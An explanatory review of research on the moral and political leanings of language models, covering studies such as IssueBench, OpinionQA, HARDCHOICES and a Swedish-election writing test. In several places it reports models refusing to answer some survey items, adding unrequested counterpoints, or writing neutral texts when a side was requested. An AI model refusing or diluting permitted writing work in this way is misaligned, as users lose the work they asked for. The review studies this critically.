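Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, attributes moral disagreement to differences in the weight people give to a few basic concerns. The current version has six: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In American surveys, liberals give most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives also give considerable weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity.

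Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, applied moral foundations theory to 21 models from six developers. The models rated 116 vignettes, each describing one small wrong, from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). In one vignette, a student copies a classmate's answers in an exam (fairness). In others, a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders (authority), and an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year (loyalty). A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the same vignettes for a study published in 2015. For most models, Kirgis averaged ten answers, and for the rest he used the probabilities the model gave to its most likely answers.

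The models ranked the vignettes in roughly the same order as people did. On average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the human sample did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The widest gap was on loyalty, where OpenAI's models were especially lenient. Only models from xAI and Meta objected at least as much as people did to mere breaches of convention, such as using an old rotary phone and refusing to buy a new one. Models from the other developers rated these at about zero.

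Kirgis then reduced each model's ratings to a point on a two-dimensional map, where models with similar ratings are close together. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were nearest to the human average, along with the smaller and earlier models from most developers. The larger and newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were further away, towards more care, fairness and liberty and less loyalty and authority.

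This result needs some caution. The main text reports 21 models and 116 vignettes, but the appendix describes the data behind the map as 16 sets of responses to 100 questions. The human average comes from one sample that was about ten years old when the models answered, and Americans' ratings may have shifted since. Newer models are usually larger and have had different post-training, so the map cannot separate the effects of size and post-training. A rating that differs from average opinion is also not necessarily mistaken. Kirgis suggests that the loyalty gap may exist because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately reward.

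The vignettes also provide little direct evidence about contested questions. Almost everyone agrees that copying in an exam is wrong, and the study measures how wrong models rate it. A model that gives care more weight than authority could still support either side on abortion, because both sides appeal to care.

### Saying a choice is hard, then making it

Contested questions often set two serious values against each other. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025), in *Crocodile Tears*, tested how models handle such conflicts by borrowing an experiment designed for people. In April 2025 they ran GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 90B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 15 times each. In every one of the 60 trials, the model faced three decisions:

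- a taboo trade-off, between a sacred value and an ordinary one, such as worker safety against profit;
- a routine trade-off, between two ordinary values, such as higher pay against a shorter commute;
- a tragic trade-off, between two sacred values, such as worker safety against reducing pollution.

The model marked its choice on a sliding scale and then answered five questions about how difficult the decision had been. Average difficulty was 2.30 for taboo trade-offs, 4.93 for routine ones and 4.69 for tragic ones. The models rated tragic choices as hard, but no harder than choosing between two jobs, whereas people find tragic choices the hardest of the three. The models differed widely. GPT-4o's ratings followed the human order in 13 of its 15 trials, and Claude's did so in one. The experiment recorded difficulty ratings and did not count how often a model said it felt conflicted.

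The models' choices on the tragic trade-offs were far more uniform. According to the Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity — then ignore it*, a press release on the version of the study in the journal *AI and Ethics*, the models converged on worker safety over environmental protection or vocational training in "nearly 87 percent" of tragic trials. Each trial involved only one model, so the figure must be the share of individual trials in which the model chose worker safety, and 52 out of 60 would give that result. The working paper also contains the figure 86.67%, but there it is the share of trials (13 out of 15) in which GPT-4o's difficulty ratings followed the human order.

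Hubbard and colleagues regard it as a kind of insincerity that the models report difficulty with tragic choices and then nearly always choose the same way. People who faced the same choices in earlier research divided about equally between the options. The researchers infer that the models have a hidden ranking of values. However, the human split is between different people, whereas the models' uniformity comes largely from asking the same four models repeatedly. One person who answered the same dilemma 15 times would probably also choose the same side every time, and could sincerely find it hard. The agreement between the four models is more informative, but it covers very few scenarios. In the only one that the paper prints in full, worker safety is also the first option, so a bias towards options in a particular position, of the kind that Huang measured, could produce some of the agreement.

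The slider readings suggest that the models were less decisive than the press release implies. The average reading was 1.48 on taboo trade-offs, where the models chose the sacred value in every trial, and 2.65 on tragic trade-offs, apparently much nearer the middle of the scale. The models leaned the same way in most trials, but they seem to have leaned less strongly when the choice was tragic.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) provides better evidence of decisiveness because it gave models the option of answering that they were undecided. Researchers asked models which of several patients should receive a scarce organ. The models rarely chose the undecided option, even when the researchers reworded it. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, a university news report on the same work, adds that the models weighted the patients' attributes very differently from how people do. The models that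 Mahajan and colleagues tested were much more likely to avoid choosing between abstract values. A model may well decline to rank two values in general and still readily choose between two patients.

### What models write about political issues

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), the largest test on political questions, uses ordinary writing requests. The researchers started from 1.77 million opening prompts in five collections of real chatbot conversations. They used a language model to find the 32,100 that touched on political issues, grouped these by meaning, and reviewed the groups by hand to get 212 issues, from the regulation of cryptocurrency to the Yugoslav Wars. They then made templates by taking real requests for help with writing and replacing the subject with a blank. For example, a request for a "poeem" about Donald Trump became a template for a "poeem" about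 any subject, with the user's misspelling kept.

Each issue had a neutral wording ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"). Combining the 212 issues, three wordings and 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 prompts. The experiments used 1,000 of the templates and collected five texts per prompt, so the neutral wording alone produced about a million texts per model. Llama 3.1 70B then graded every text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate category for refusals. In a check against human labels, it often confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never labelled a text in favour as a text against.

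Röttger and colleagues tested eight models in November 2024, and each took the same stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues, and was mostly neutral on 69 of them and took a side on 111. Nearly everyone shares some of its strongest stances, such as condemning domestic violence and racism. It was also almost always positive about cutting carbon emissions and using gender-inclusive language, which divide Americans. On the ethics of abortion it was nearly always neutral.

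The names of the issues may explain part of this. Few people would write against "helping the homeless", and a writer can't easily be for or against "the ethics of abortion", so a neutral text is the natural result. But the names can't explain everything. On "the ethics of the death penalty", which is worded the same way as the abortion issue, texts against the death penalty outnumbered texts in favour by about 50 percentage points. On legalising same-sex marriage, the margin in favour was over 90 percentage points.

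The eight models, from four developers, wrote with nearly the same slant. No two models differed by more than 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions of stances) to 1 (completely different ones). The clearest exceptions concerned China. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was often neutral about internet restrictions in China, while the other models were critical. Its most common stance on China's political system was favourable, and it was almost never critical.

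Users can override most of these defaults. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly positive texts on 167 of the 212 issues when asked for positive ones, and mostly negative texts on 197 when asked for negative ones. Some of the failures are probably welcome, since the issues include fascism and white supremacy. Even when it complied, the model often added an unrequested point for the other side. The more favourable a model was towards an issue by default, the harder it was to get a wholly negative text from it.

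### Surveys, bills and court cases

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, placed models on the same scales as American voters, legislators and judges. Their 2026 revision covers 43 models. For the comparison with voters, they told 41 of the models to pretend to be a US voter and to support or oppose each of 46 policies from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed 60,000 Americans. They also had models vote on 1,221 bills as a member of Congress and on 1,749 cases as a Supreme Court justice.

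All 41 models were on the Democratic side of the survey's scale. The most conservative, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, were only slightly to the right of the average voter who identifies weakly as a Democrat. On the bills, the models were spread across the gap between the two parties. On the court cases, most agreed with Republican-appointed justices about as often as with Democratic-appointed ones, partly because many decisions are unanimous or nearly so.

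The ranking of the models also changed with the task. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most liberal models on the survey and among the most conservative on bills, while Phi 3.5 MoE was the reverse. Whether one model is to the left of another can therefore depend on the kind of question.

To measure how consistently each model took one side, Aldahoul and colleagues scored every conservative survey answer as +1 and every liberal one as −1, then calculated the variance. The variance is 0 when all the answers are on the same side and 1 when they split evenly. The models averaged 0.60, which is the variance of answers split roughly 82% to 18%. That is about the same as voters who identify strongly with a party (0.61), while the median voter scored 0.79.

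Aldahoul and colleagues scored each vote on bills and court cases by whether it matched the majority of Republicans or of Democrats. The median variance was 0.99 on cases, which corresponds to a split of about 45% to 55%, and 0.66 on bills, which corresponds to about 21% to 79%. These figures support the researchers' claim that the models split almost evenly on cases, but not their same claim about bills, where the votes were not much more scattered than the survey answers.

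Their explanation is that the political direction of a survey question is obvious, while that of a bill or a court case usually isn't. Anyone who follows American politics knows which party would favour a ban on assault rifles, but it is much harder to say which would favour a particular reading of a bankruptcy statute. If models respond to political cues in the question, their answers will consistently match one party's positions when the cues are strong and vary between the parties when the cues are missing.

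The models may instead have been answering the legal question. Many cases depend on procedure or the wording of a law, and an impartial judge might also side with each camp about half the time. The real justices were far more consistent, with a median variance of 0.30, but that figure measures how often each justice voted with their own bloc, which is slightly different. A better test would give models the same bill with and without the sponsoring party's name. If party cues explain the pattern, the votes should be more partisan when the party is named.

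Models' consistency on the survey seems to come from post-training. Aldahoul and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three models: Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Most of the base versions were near the political centre, and all three mixed liberal and conservative answers at least as much as the median voter does. The chat versions were all close to the average strong Democrat, and their answers were much less mixed. The sample is small and the models are older, but all three shifted in the same direction.

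Asking models to pretend to be voters does not explain the lean. Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the survey with other wordings, including one without any role, and measured agreement with the original answers by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged about 0.7 for the 33 models that took a position on at least half of the items under every wording. They call the positions "essentially invariant", which somewhat overstates their stability. For a model that supports half the policies and opposes the other half, a kappa of 0.7 means that about 15% of its answers changed. That is too few to move a model across the political spectrum, but enough to make any single answer unreliable. When the prompt asked models to answer as an LLM, several declined to take any position.

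### In real conversations

Few users ask a chatbot to pretend to be a voter, so Aldahoul and colleagues took users' questions from 1,019 real political conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and sent them to five other models. Three grading models labelled each answer conservative, neutral or liberal, and the study used the majority label. The table shows the results for the 883 conversations in which all three graders gave a valid label.

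| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original answers) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% |

Liberal answers outnumber conservative ones for every model, but most answers are neutral. A survey that allows only "support" or "oppose" therefore poorly reflects what users usually read. The graders agreed only modestly (an average kappa of 0.38), so small differences between models mean little.

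Graders labelled 59.4% of Grok's replies to prompts about Nazi alternate history as conservative, and those conservative replies make up about a third of its conservative total. Writing a story in which Germany won the war is not a conservative policy position. But Grok also leaned conservative on war and surveillance. On criminal justice and economic systems it was about as liberal as the most liberal models, so its conservative and liberal leanings nearly cancel out in the average.

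In an experiment with 1,523 Americans, these leanings had no detectable effect on users' policy opinions when the model had no instructions to argue a side. Aldahoul and colleagues had participants discuss a policy for three minutes with a model known to lean liberal or conservative on that topic, and then support or oppose the policy. The effect was 10.6 percentage points larger when the model was instructed to argue a side. The experiment tested a single short conversation, so it cannot rule out a slow influence on people who consult the same model for years.

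### Positions issue by issue

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a moderate overall score can conceal strong positions that offset each other, as it does in many voters. In their survey data, Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Among eight models they compared in detail, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini the most conservative on climate. GPT-4o, by contrast, was close to or to the left of strong Democrats on nearly every issue.

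However, such offsetting is uncommon on the survey. Across all combinations of model and issue, about half the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The rest fell between the two. The most liberal positions were mostly on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the two parties' strong supporters. "Left-leaning" is therefore a fair description of the average, but it overstates how far left models are on guns and taxes and understates it on healthcare.

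The positions models state on abortion depend heavily on the format of the task. GPT-4o-mini almost always wrote neutral texts about the ethics of abortion, while models that had to support or oppose specific abortion policies gave answers that researchers could place between the parties' positions or beyond them. Both kinds of answer are stated positions, but one can't be predicted from the other. On the death penalty, the models in *IssueBench* took a side in free writing even without being told to.

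The liberal lean on policy surveys is the best-supported finding in this section for models released in 2026. The revised study by Aldahoul and colleagues includes GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3, and the replayed conversations show a milder lean in the same direction. The results on moral foundations and tragic trade-offs come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The near-identical slant that Röttger and colleagues found in late 2024 may already be out of date, because the share of neutral answers in the replayed conversations ranged from 64% for Mistral Large 3 to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two studies used different prompts and graders, so testing whether the models have really diverged would mean running *IssueBench* on the newer ones.

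## Whose opinions do models match?

When language models answer opinion surveys, their answers tend to resemble those of educated, well-off people in Western countries more than those of other groups. Researchers found this pattern when they compared models with Americans in 2023, and again when they compared current commercial models with people across Europe in 2026. The resemblance is loose, though, and how close it looks depends partly on how researchers calculate it.

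### Measuring a match

The standard method comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023). They built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. For each question, they compared the distribution of a group's answers with the probabilities the model assigned to the options' letters, which they read directly from the model. They left out the option to refuse.

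They compared the two using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement that would turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one option costs 0.1, and moving them by three options costs 0.3. "Strongly agree" is therefore further from "strongly disagree" than from "agree", which a simple count of matching answers would miss. With W for this distance and N for the number of options, the score is

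match = the average over all questions of [1 − W(model, group) / (N − 1)].

Dividing by N − 1, the largest possible distance, keeps the score between 0 and 1, where 1 means identical distributions.

Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Group A's answers divide 40/30/20/10 per cent and group B's divide 10/20/30/40. A model always picks the first option. Matching group A would mean moving 30% of the model's answers one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps, an average of 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0 steps per answer. Dividing by 3 and subtracting from 1 gives a score of 0.67. For group B, the average is 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.0 steps, and the score is 0.33.

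The table adds three other imaginary models.

| What the model does | Match with group A | Match with group B |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Always picks the second option | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Picks at random, each option equally often | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Reproduces group A's answers exactly | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The model that always gives group A's most popular answer matches group A less well than a model that picks at random. Group A's members disagree with each other, and a model that always gives the same answer does not reproduce that disagreement, so it cannot score above 0.73 with the group. A low score can therefore mean either that the model disagrees with the group or only that it answers more consistently than the group does.

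### Sixty American groups

Santurkar and colleagues compared the opinions of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it, defined by traits such as party, income, religion and age. All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

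The base models were closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to liberals and to people with high incomes and more education. AI21's post-trained model stayed much like the base models, so post-training does not always cause this shift. None of the models matched people over 65, widowed people or frequent churchgoers well. Santurkar and colleagues point out that almost none of the workers who gave feedback for OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT models were over 65. That fits the poor match with this age group, but OpenAI had not published who rated the models tested in the study.

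The scores for OpenAI's base model davinci and its post-trained text-davinci-003 show what the shift consisted of.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

After post-training, the model matches every group in the table less well, including liberals. Liberals became the political group it matches best because its match with conservatives and moderates fell further.

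Much of the general fall probably comes from low variance in the models' answers. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option, including more than 99% on approving of Joe Biden. To test whether this explained the poor match, Santurkar and colleagues adjusted each political group's distribution of answers on contentious topics so that it mainly reflected the group's most popular answers. The model's answers then came close to those of liberals and moderates. It was giving the typical liberal answer more consistently than real liberals do. Aldahoul and colleagues found the same low variance in newer chat models.

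The closest group also changed with the topic. On religion, for example, text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually brought its answers a little closer to that group's, but the model still matched some groups better than others. All nine models are long out of date.

### Countries and the map of values

OpinionQA covers only the United States. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the idea to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model. Their score, one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, measures how much the model's distribution of answers overlaps with a country's, but ignores the order of the options. If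 everyone in a country chooses "agree", a model that always chooses "strongly agree" scores no better than one that always chooses "strongly disagree".

The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. As with OpinionQA, its answers were often far less divided than the public's. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians chose the economy.

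Durmus and colleagues also asked the model how someone from a given country would answer. This moved its answers towards that country's, though it sometimes relied on stereotypes. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, and 42.1% said it was acceptable. When asked how a Russian would answer, the model gave these options probabilities of 73.9% and 0.5%.

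Researchers also compare models with countries by placing both on a map based on the World Values Survey. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the map's two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, authority and national pride, to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which stress security and conformity, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. In 2024, Tao and colleagues used ten survey questions to place five GPT models on this map, and all five landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

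Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models and 88 countries. Ten of the models, including four from China, were in the self-expression half of the map. Two of the Chinese models scored too high on the secular axis to fit on the printed map, so a model can be in the same half as Western countries without closely resembling any of them. The remaining two models could not be placed because they would not answer some questions. Llama 3.1 8B never said whether homosexuality or abortion was justifiable in any of 30 wordings.

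Models' exact positions are much less reliable than the half they fall in. Changing the instructions from a neutral tone to a friendly or combative one moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, a distance comparable to the gaps between countries. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad added the variation from repeated sampling to the variation from rewording, and divided the sum by the spread between models. In 49 of 117 cases, the result exceeded 1, meaning that the noise was larger than the differences between models. The abortion question was the least reliable of the ten. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings, though its answers had a standard deviation of only 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

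However, this ratio compares models with each other, not with countries. If all the models gave similar answers, the spread between them would be small and the ratio high, even if the group clearly differed from most countries. The noise is therefore a good reason to distrust a claim that one model is more Scandinavian than another, but a weaker reason to doubt that models lean towards self-expression. Most of the 12 models are small or old, so the positions of current commercial models remain uncertain.

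### European groups in 2026

The best recent evidence on groups within countries is *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026). The study compared the answers of ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with those of 50,116 people who answered the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times, took its most frequent answer, and measured how far this was from each person's answer. A model can therefore score well without reproducing the spread of opinion in a group.

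People with more education, higher incomes or more interest in politics matched the models better, and religious people matched them less well. The widest gap between social groups was 0.051, between Protestants and Muslims. The gap between the best-matched country, Sweden, and the worst-matched, Bulgaria, was 0.090. These gaps are modest. One step on a five-point question counts as 0.2, so on such questions a gap of 0.090 means the models were on average less than half a step closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians.

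Models match opinions in richer countries better, but this does not seem to be mainly because people there are more educated and better paid. The differences between countries barely shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted each national sample to have roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics. They also found that some models were closer to the young and others to the old, without the general disadvantage for older people seen in OpinionQA.

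The ranking of the models shows another weakness of such scores. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest overall matches, at 0.745 and 0.708, and Wightman and colleagues single out both for tending to answer at the middle of the scale. On a five-point scale, the middle is at most two steps from anyone's answer, while an answer at one end can be four steps away. A noncommittal model can therefore match a divided public better than a model with definite positions. Wightman and colleagues conclude that people's tendency to give extreme answers does not explain the study's main findings but may explain part of the pattern for these two models.

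They also dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered, so that they could compare all ten models on the same set. Most of the dropped questions were about controversial topics or specific institutions, so the scores are least informative about highly contested questions.

### Language and country of origin

Durmus and colleagues found that translating their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not make the model's answers more like those of people who speak those languages. When asked in Russian, the model still answered more like Americans and Canadians than like Russians. But the language of a question can change a model's answers even when it doesn't bring them closer to the opinions of that language's speakers. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, gave four models 260 questions from the World Values Survey in English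 and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model.

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) also found large effects of language in written texts. Lim and Röttger used the method of *IssueBench* to have two American and two Chinese models write about 60 political issues in both English and Chinese. The issues came from American and Chinese news, and half concerned each country. The table gives the share of texts that were mostly or entirely critical.

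| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.4% | 17.9% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | 39.7% | 32.6% | 17.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.1% | 14.8% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 27.1% | 10.8% | 19.0% | 30.4% |

All four models were less critical on China issues when they wrote in Chinese. Lim and Röttger say the models also became more critical of the United States in Chinese, but in the totals this is true only of the two Chinese models, while the American models became slightly less critical. An English-only test would have found DeepSeek about as critical on China issues as GPT-4o-mini, and would have missed most of the difference between Chinese and American models on US issues.

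On average, changing the language altered the stances slightly more than changing the model's country of origin. Language mattered most for Chinese issues such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance and the handling of COVID-19. The model's origin mattered more than language for most of the American issues.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, covered more developers and avoided asking about politics directly. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures with prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They tested each model in up to six languages. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reported that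 the study was published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

The ratings varied with the language used and the developer's region. American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models writing in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with progressive causes, while Grok was more favourable to figures associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority.

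Since each model rated its own descriptions, some of these differences may come from how the models judge a text rather than how they write one. The study's title also goes further than its evidence, since Buyl and colleagues did not measure what any developer's staff believe, and they say they did not try to identify the causes of the differences. A model's country of origin could affect its answers through the training text, the raters, the company's policies or the law. The models date from 2024, so the contrast between Gemini and Grok may no longer hold.

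### Does matching a group make a model biased?

Having opinions closest to those of liberals or Swedes doesn't by itself show that a model is biased. For example, text-davinci-003 is closest to liberals but matches them less well than the base model did. Being closest to a group also doesn't show that the model favours that group's interests or treats its members better.

A model may match a group because both are right about something. The European Social Survey asks whether natural processes or human activity cause climate change. If educated people accept the science more often, a model that answers correctly will match them better, and counting that part of the match as bias would be a mistake.

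Facts can't explain all of these differences, because the same survey also asks a moral question: whether gay and lesbian couples should have the same adoption rights as straight couples. Wightman and colleagues suggest that items like this may explain why religious people match less well, since most models either supported equal rights or refused to answer. On this question, the match does reflect a moral stance. Comparing that stance with public opinion can't show whether it is a bias, because that depends on whether the stance is mistaken, or whether a model should state one at all.

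Buyl and colleagues argue that neutrality is culturally defined, so researchers should describe the differences between models without calling any of them biased. They may be right that there is no neutral standard, but some faults can be identified without one. DeepSeek wrote critical texts on China issues 34.1% of the time in English and 14.8% of the time in Chinese, although the Chinese government's record does not change with the language. Readers in different countries may need different background, which could justify a change of emphasis but not a more favourable assessment for one set of readers.

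### Would matching the public be neutral?

A developer could try to remove the lean by training a model to match the average citizen. The model would be more representative but would still take positions, since the majority's view of abortion is one side's view or a compromise between the two. The developer would also have to choose a public. A model that matched Americans on democracy and the economy would differ greatly from Russians, and one that matched the whole world would differ greatly from both. Opinions also change, so a survey sample like the one in Kirgis's study goes out of date. Santurkar and colleagues warn that matching a group more closely can be undesirable, for example if the model reproduces racist views. They present their score as a way to examine models, not as a target.

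Averages are especially misleading when people are polarised. If half the public strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, the average falls in the middle, and a model that gave that answer would represent no one's opinion. An alternative is to look for answers that both sides approve of, which may differ from the average of their views.

A model could match the whole distribution of opinion instead of the average. In the worked example, a model that did this perfectly for group A would answer "strongly agree" to 40% of the users who asked and "strongly disagree" to 10%. This is the right behaviour for simulating a survey, but it would make the moral advice each user receives depend on chance. Users would not know that others had received the opposite answer, and a user who asked twice could get contradictory advice. A model that gives everyone the same answer avoids this,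 but it will always score below a perfect match on OpinionQA for any question that divides people.

A model could also describe the distribution in its reply, by telling every user that 40% of the group strongly agree and 10% strongly disagree. This reply would be consistent, and accurate if the polling data were good. It would not improve the model's OpinionQA score, which uses only the probabilities of the option letters. It would also leave the moral question open, since how many people hold a view does not show whether it is right.

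## When do models decline to give a verdict?

Whether a model declines to give a verdict depends heavily on the task and the answers it can choose from. Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal" or "depends" when comparing two values, and every model did so at least 48% of the time. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) asked models to choose between disputed policies and found that they rarely declared themselves neutral. The two studies asked different kinds of question and offered different ways to avoid a verdict, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

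### Comparing values and choosing policies

Mahajan and colleagues used 16 values that earlier researchers had drawn from the published principles of Anthropic and OpenAI. They paired each value with every other in both orders and asked about each pair in five wordings, for 1,200 questions per model. One wording was "When these two values are in tension, which should generally take priority?" The model could pick either value, give both equal weight, or answer that it depends or that it cannot decide.

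Qwen 3 8B answered "it depends" most of the time when asked to weigh privacy against security without being told whose privacy was at stake or what the threat was. This is a natural answer, because someone who cares about both would want to know those details before deciding.

Nikolaev's dataset, HARDCHOICES, consists of narrow policy questions that often divide people in the same political camp. For example, Germany has closed its nuclear power stations while France still runs its plants, and New Zealand has legalised sex work while Sweden punishes the buyers. The model answers on a five-point scale from support for one policy to support for the other. The scale includes an option for indifference but none for "it depends".

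That restriction alone could produce part of the difference. Suppose a model usually replies that nuclear power makes sense for a country with few other sources of clean energy but not for one with plenty. With the options that Mahajan and colleagues offered, it could answer "depends". On Nikolaev's scale, it would have to answer that it is indifferent, which is a different claim, or choose the policy it supports in more cases. The same position could then be counted as a withheld verdict in Mahajan's study and as a lean in Nikolaev's.

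The type of question also matters. Mahajan and colleagues offered models the same four kinds of answer for 3,000 concrete dilemmas in which an AI system has to choose between two actions, for instance while monitoring a clinical trial. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly chose an action, but Mistral's 8-billion-parameter models stayed neutral in nearly every dilemma, and Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time. Concrete detail therefore seems enough to make only some models decide.

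How often a model stays neutral can depend on the format of the task, even when the questions stay the same. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) had five models judge answers to questions on which people have no consensus. On one set of questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku was neutral in 60% of cases when it graded answers one at a time, but in less than 1% when it compared two answers side by side. The smaller of two Llama models fell from 34% to zero. Both formats allowed neutral judgements, so comparing answers side by side probably prompts models to pick one.

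A low neutrality rate does not show that a model has firm positions. Nikolaev found that the models' answers were often incoherent, although the models agreed with each other remarkably closely on the issues where they did take a stance. A model that supported nuclear power the first time it was asked and opposed it the next would never count as neutral, even though it had no stable position. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which compared models with Swiss political parties, found that two models voted "no" in national referendums whatever the political direction of the proposal. They took a side every time, but one cannot infer what they favoured from their votes.

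Both results may arise because models often lack a strong preference between the options, so they give a noncommittal answer when the format makes that easy and otherwise pick an option. This explanation fits both studies, but neither tests it, because the studies differ in their questions, answer options and models all at once. A direct test would add a "depends" option to HARDCHOICES and run the same models with and without it.

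*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) proposes a statistical method for measuring a model's tendency to avoid questions separately from its tendency to lean to one side. It gives the model the option "I choose not to answer" and analyses the results in two stages using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a trait from a pattern of answers to many questions. If the two tendencies were not separated, a model that answered only the easy questions could look moderate or extreme depending on which questions it skipped.

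### Writing tasks in the Swedish election

When a user asks for an essay, the model writes free text instead of choosing from a list of options. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) studied such requests before the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026. The researchers took 97 policy proposals from online questionnaires that match voters with parties and added ten of their own. They combined these with 77 writing tasks from IssueBench, such as speeches, letters and policy briefs, which they translated into Swedish.

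With neutral, positive and negative wordings, as in IssueBench, this makes 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 across the six models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into IssueBench's categories. The table covers the neutral wording and counts the proposals on which at least half of a model's texts fell into a single category.

| Model | Neutral | Only or mostly supportive | No category reached half |
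|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 7 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 48 |

The models almost never declined by refusing. Refusals made up 0.9% of all texts and 2.9% of DeepSeek's, the highest rate of any model. DeepSeek also returned 1,720 blank replies, but nearly all of these had hit the length limit, so Bruinsma and colleagues treated them as missing data.

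No model wrote mostly critical texts on any proposal, probably more because of the prompts than the models. The paper's example of a neutral prompt, given in English, asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", whereas the IssueBench prompts that Röttger and colleagues called neutral only named a subject, such as capitalism. A model that does as asked will argue for the euro, so the supportive column largely measures how literally each model followed a one-sided request. Grok's 50 therefore doesn't mean that it holds 50 political positions.

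GPT's 77 neutral majorities are more striking because the requests often presupposed one side and the model replied with a text that took neither. Some users would welcome that, and others would think the model had not done what they asked.

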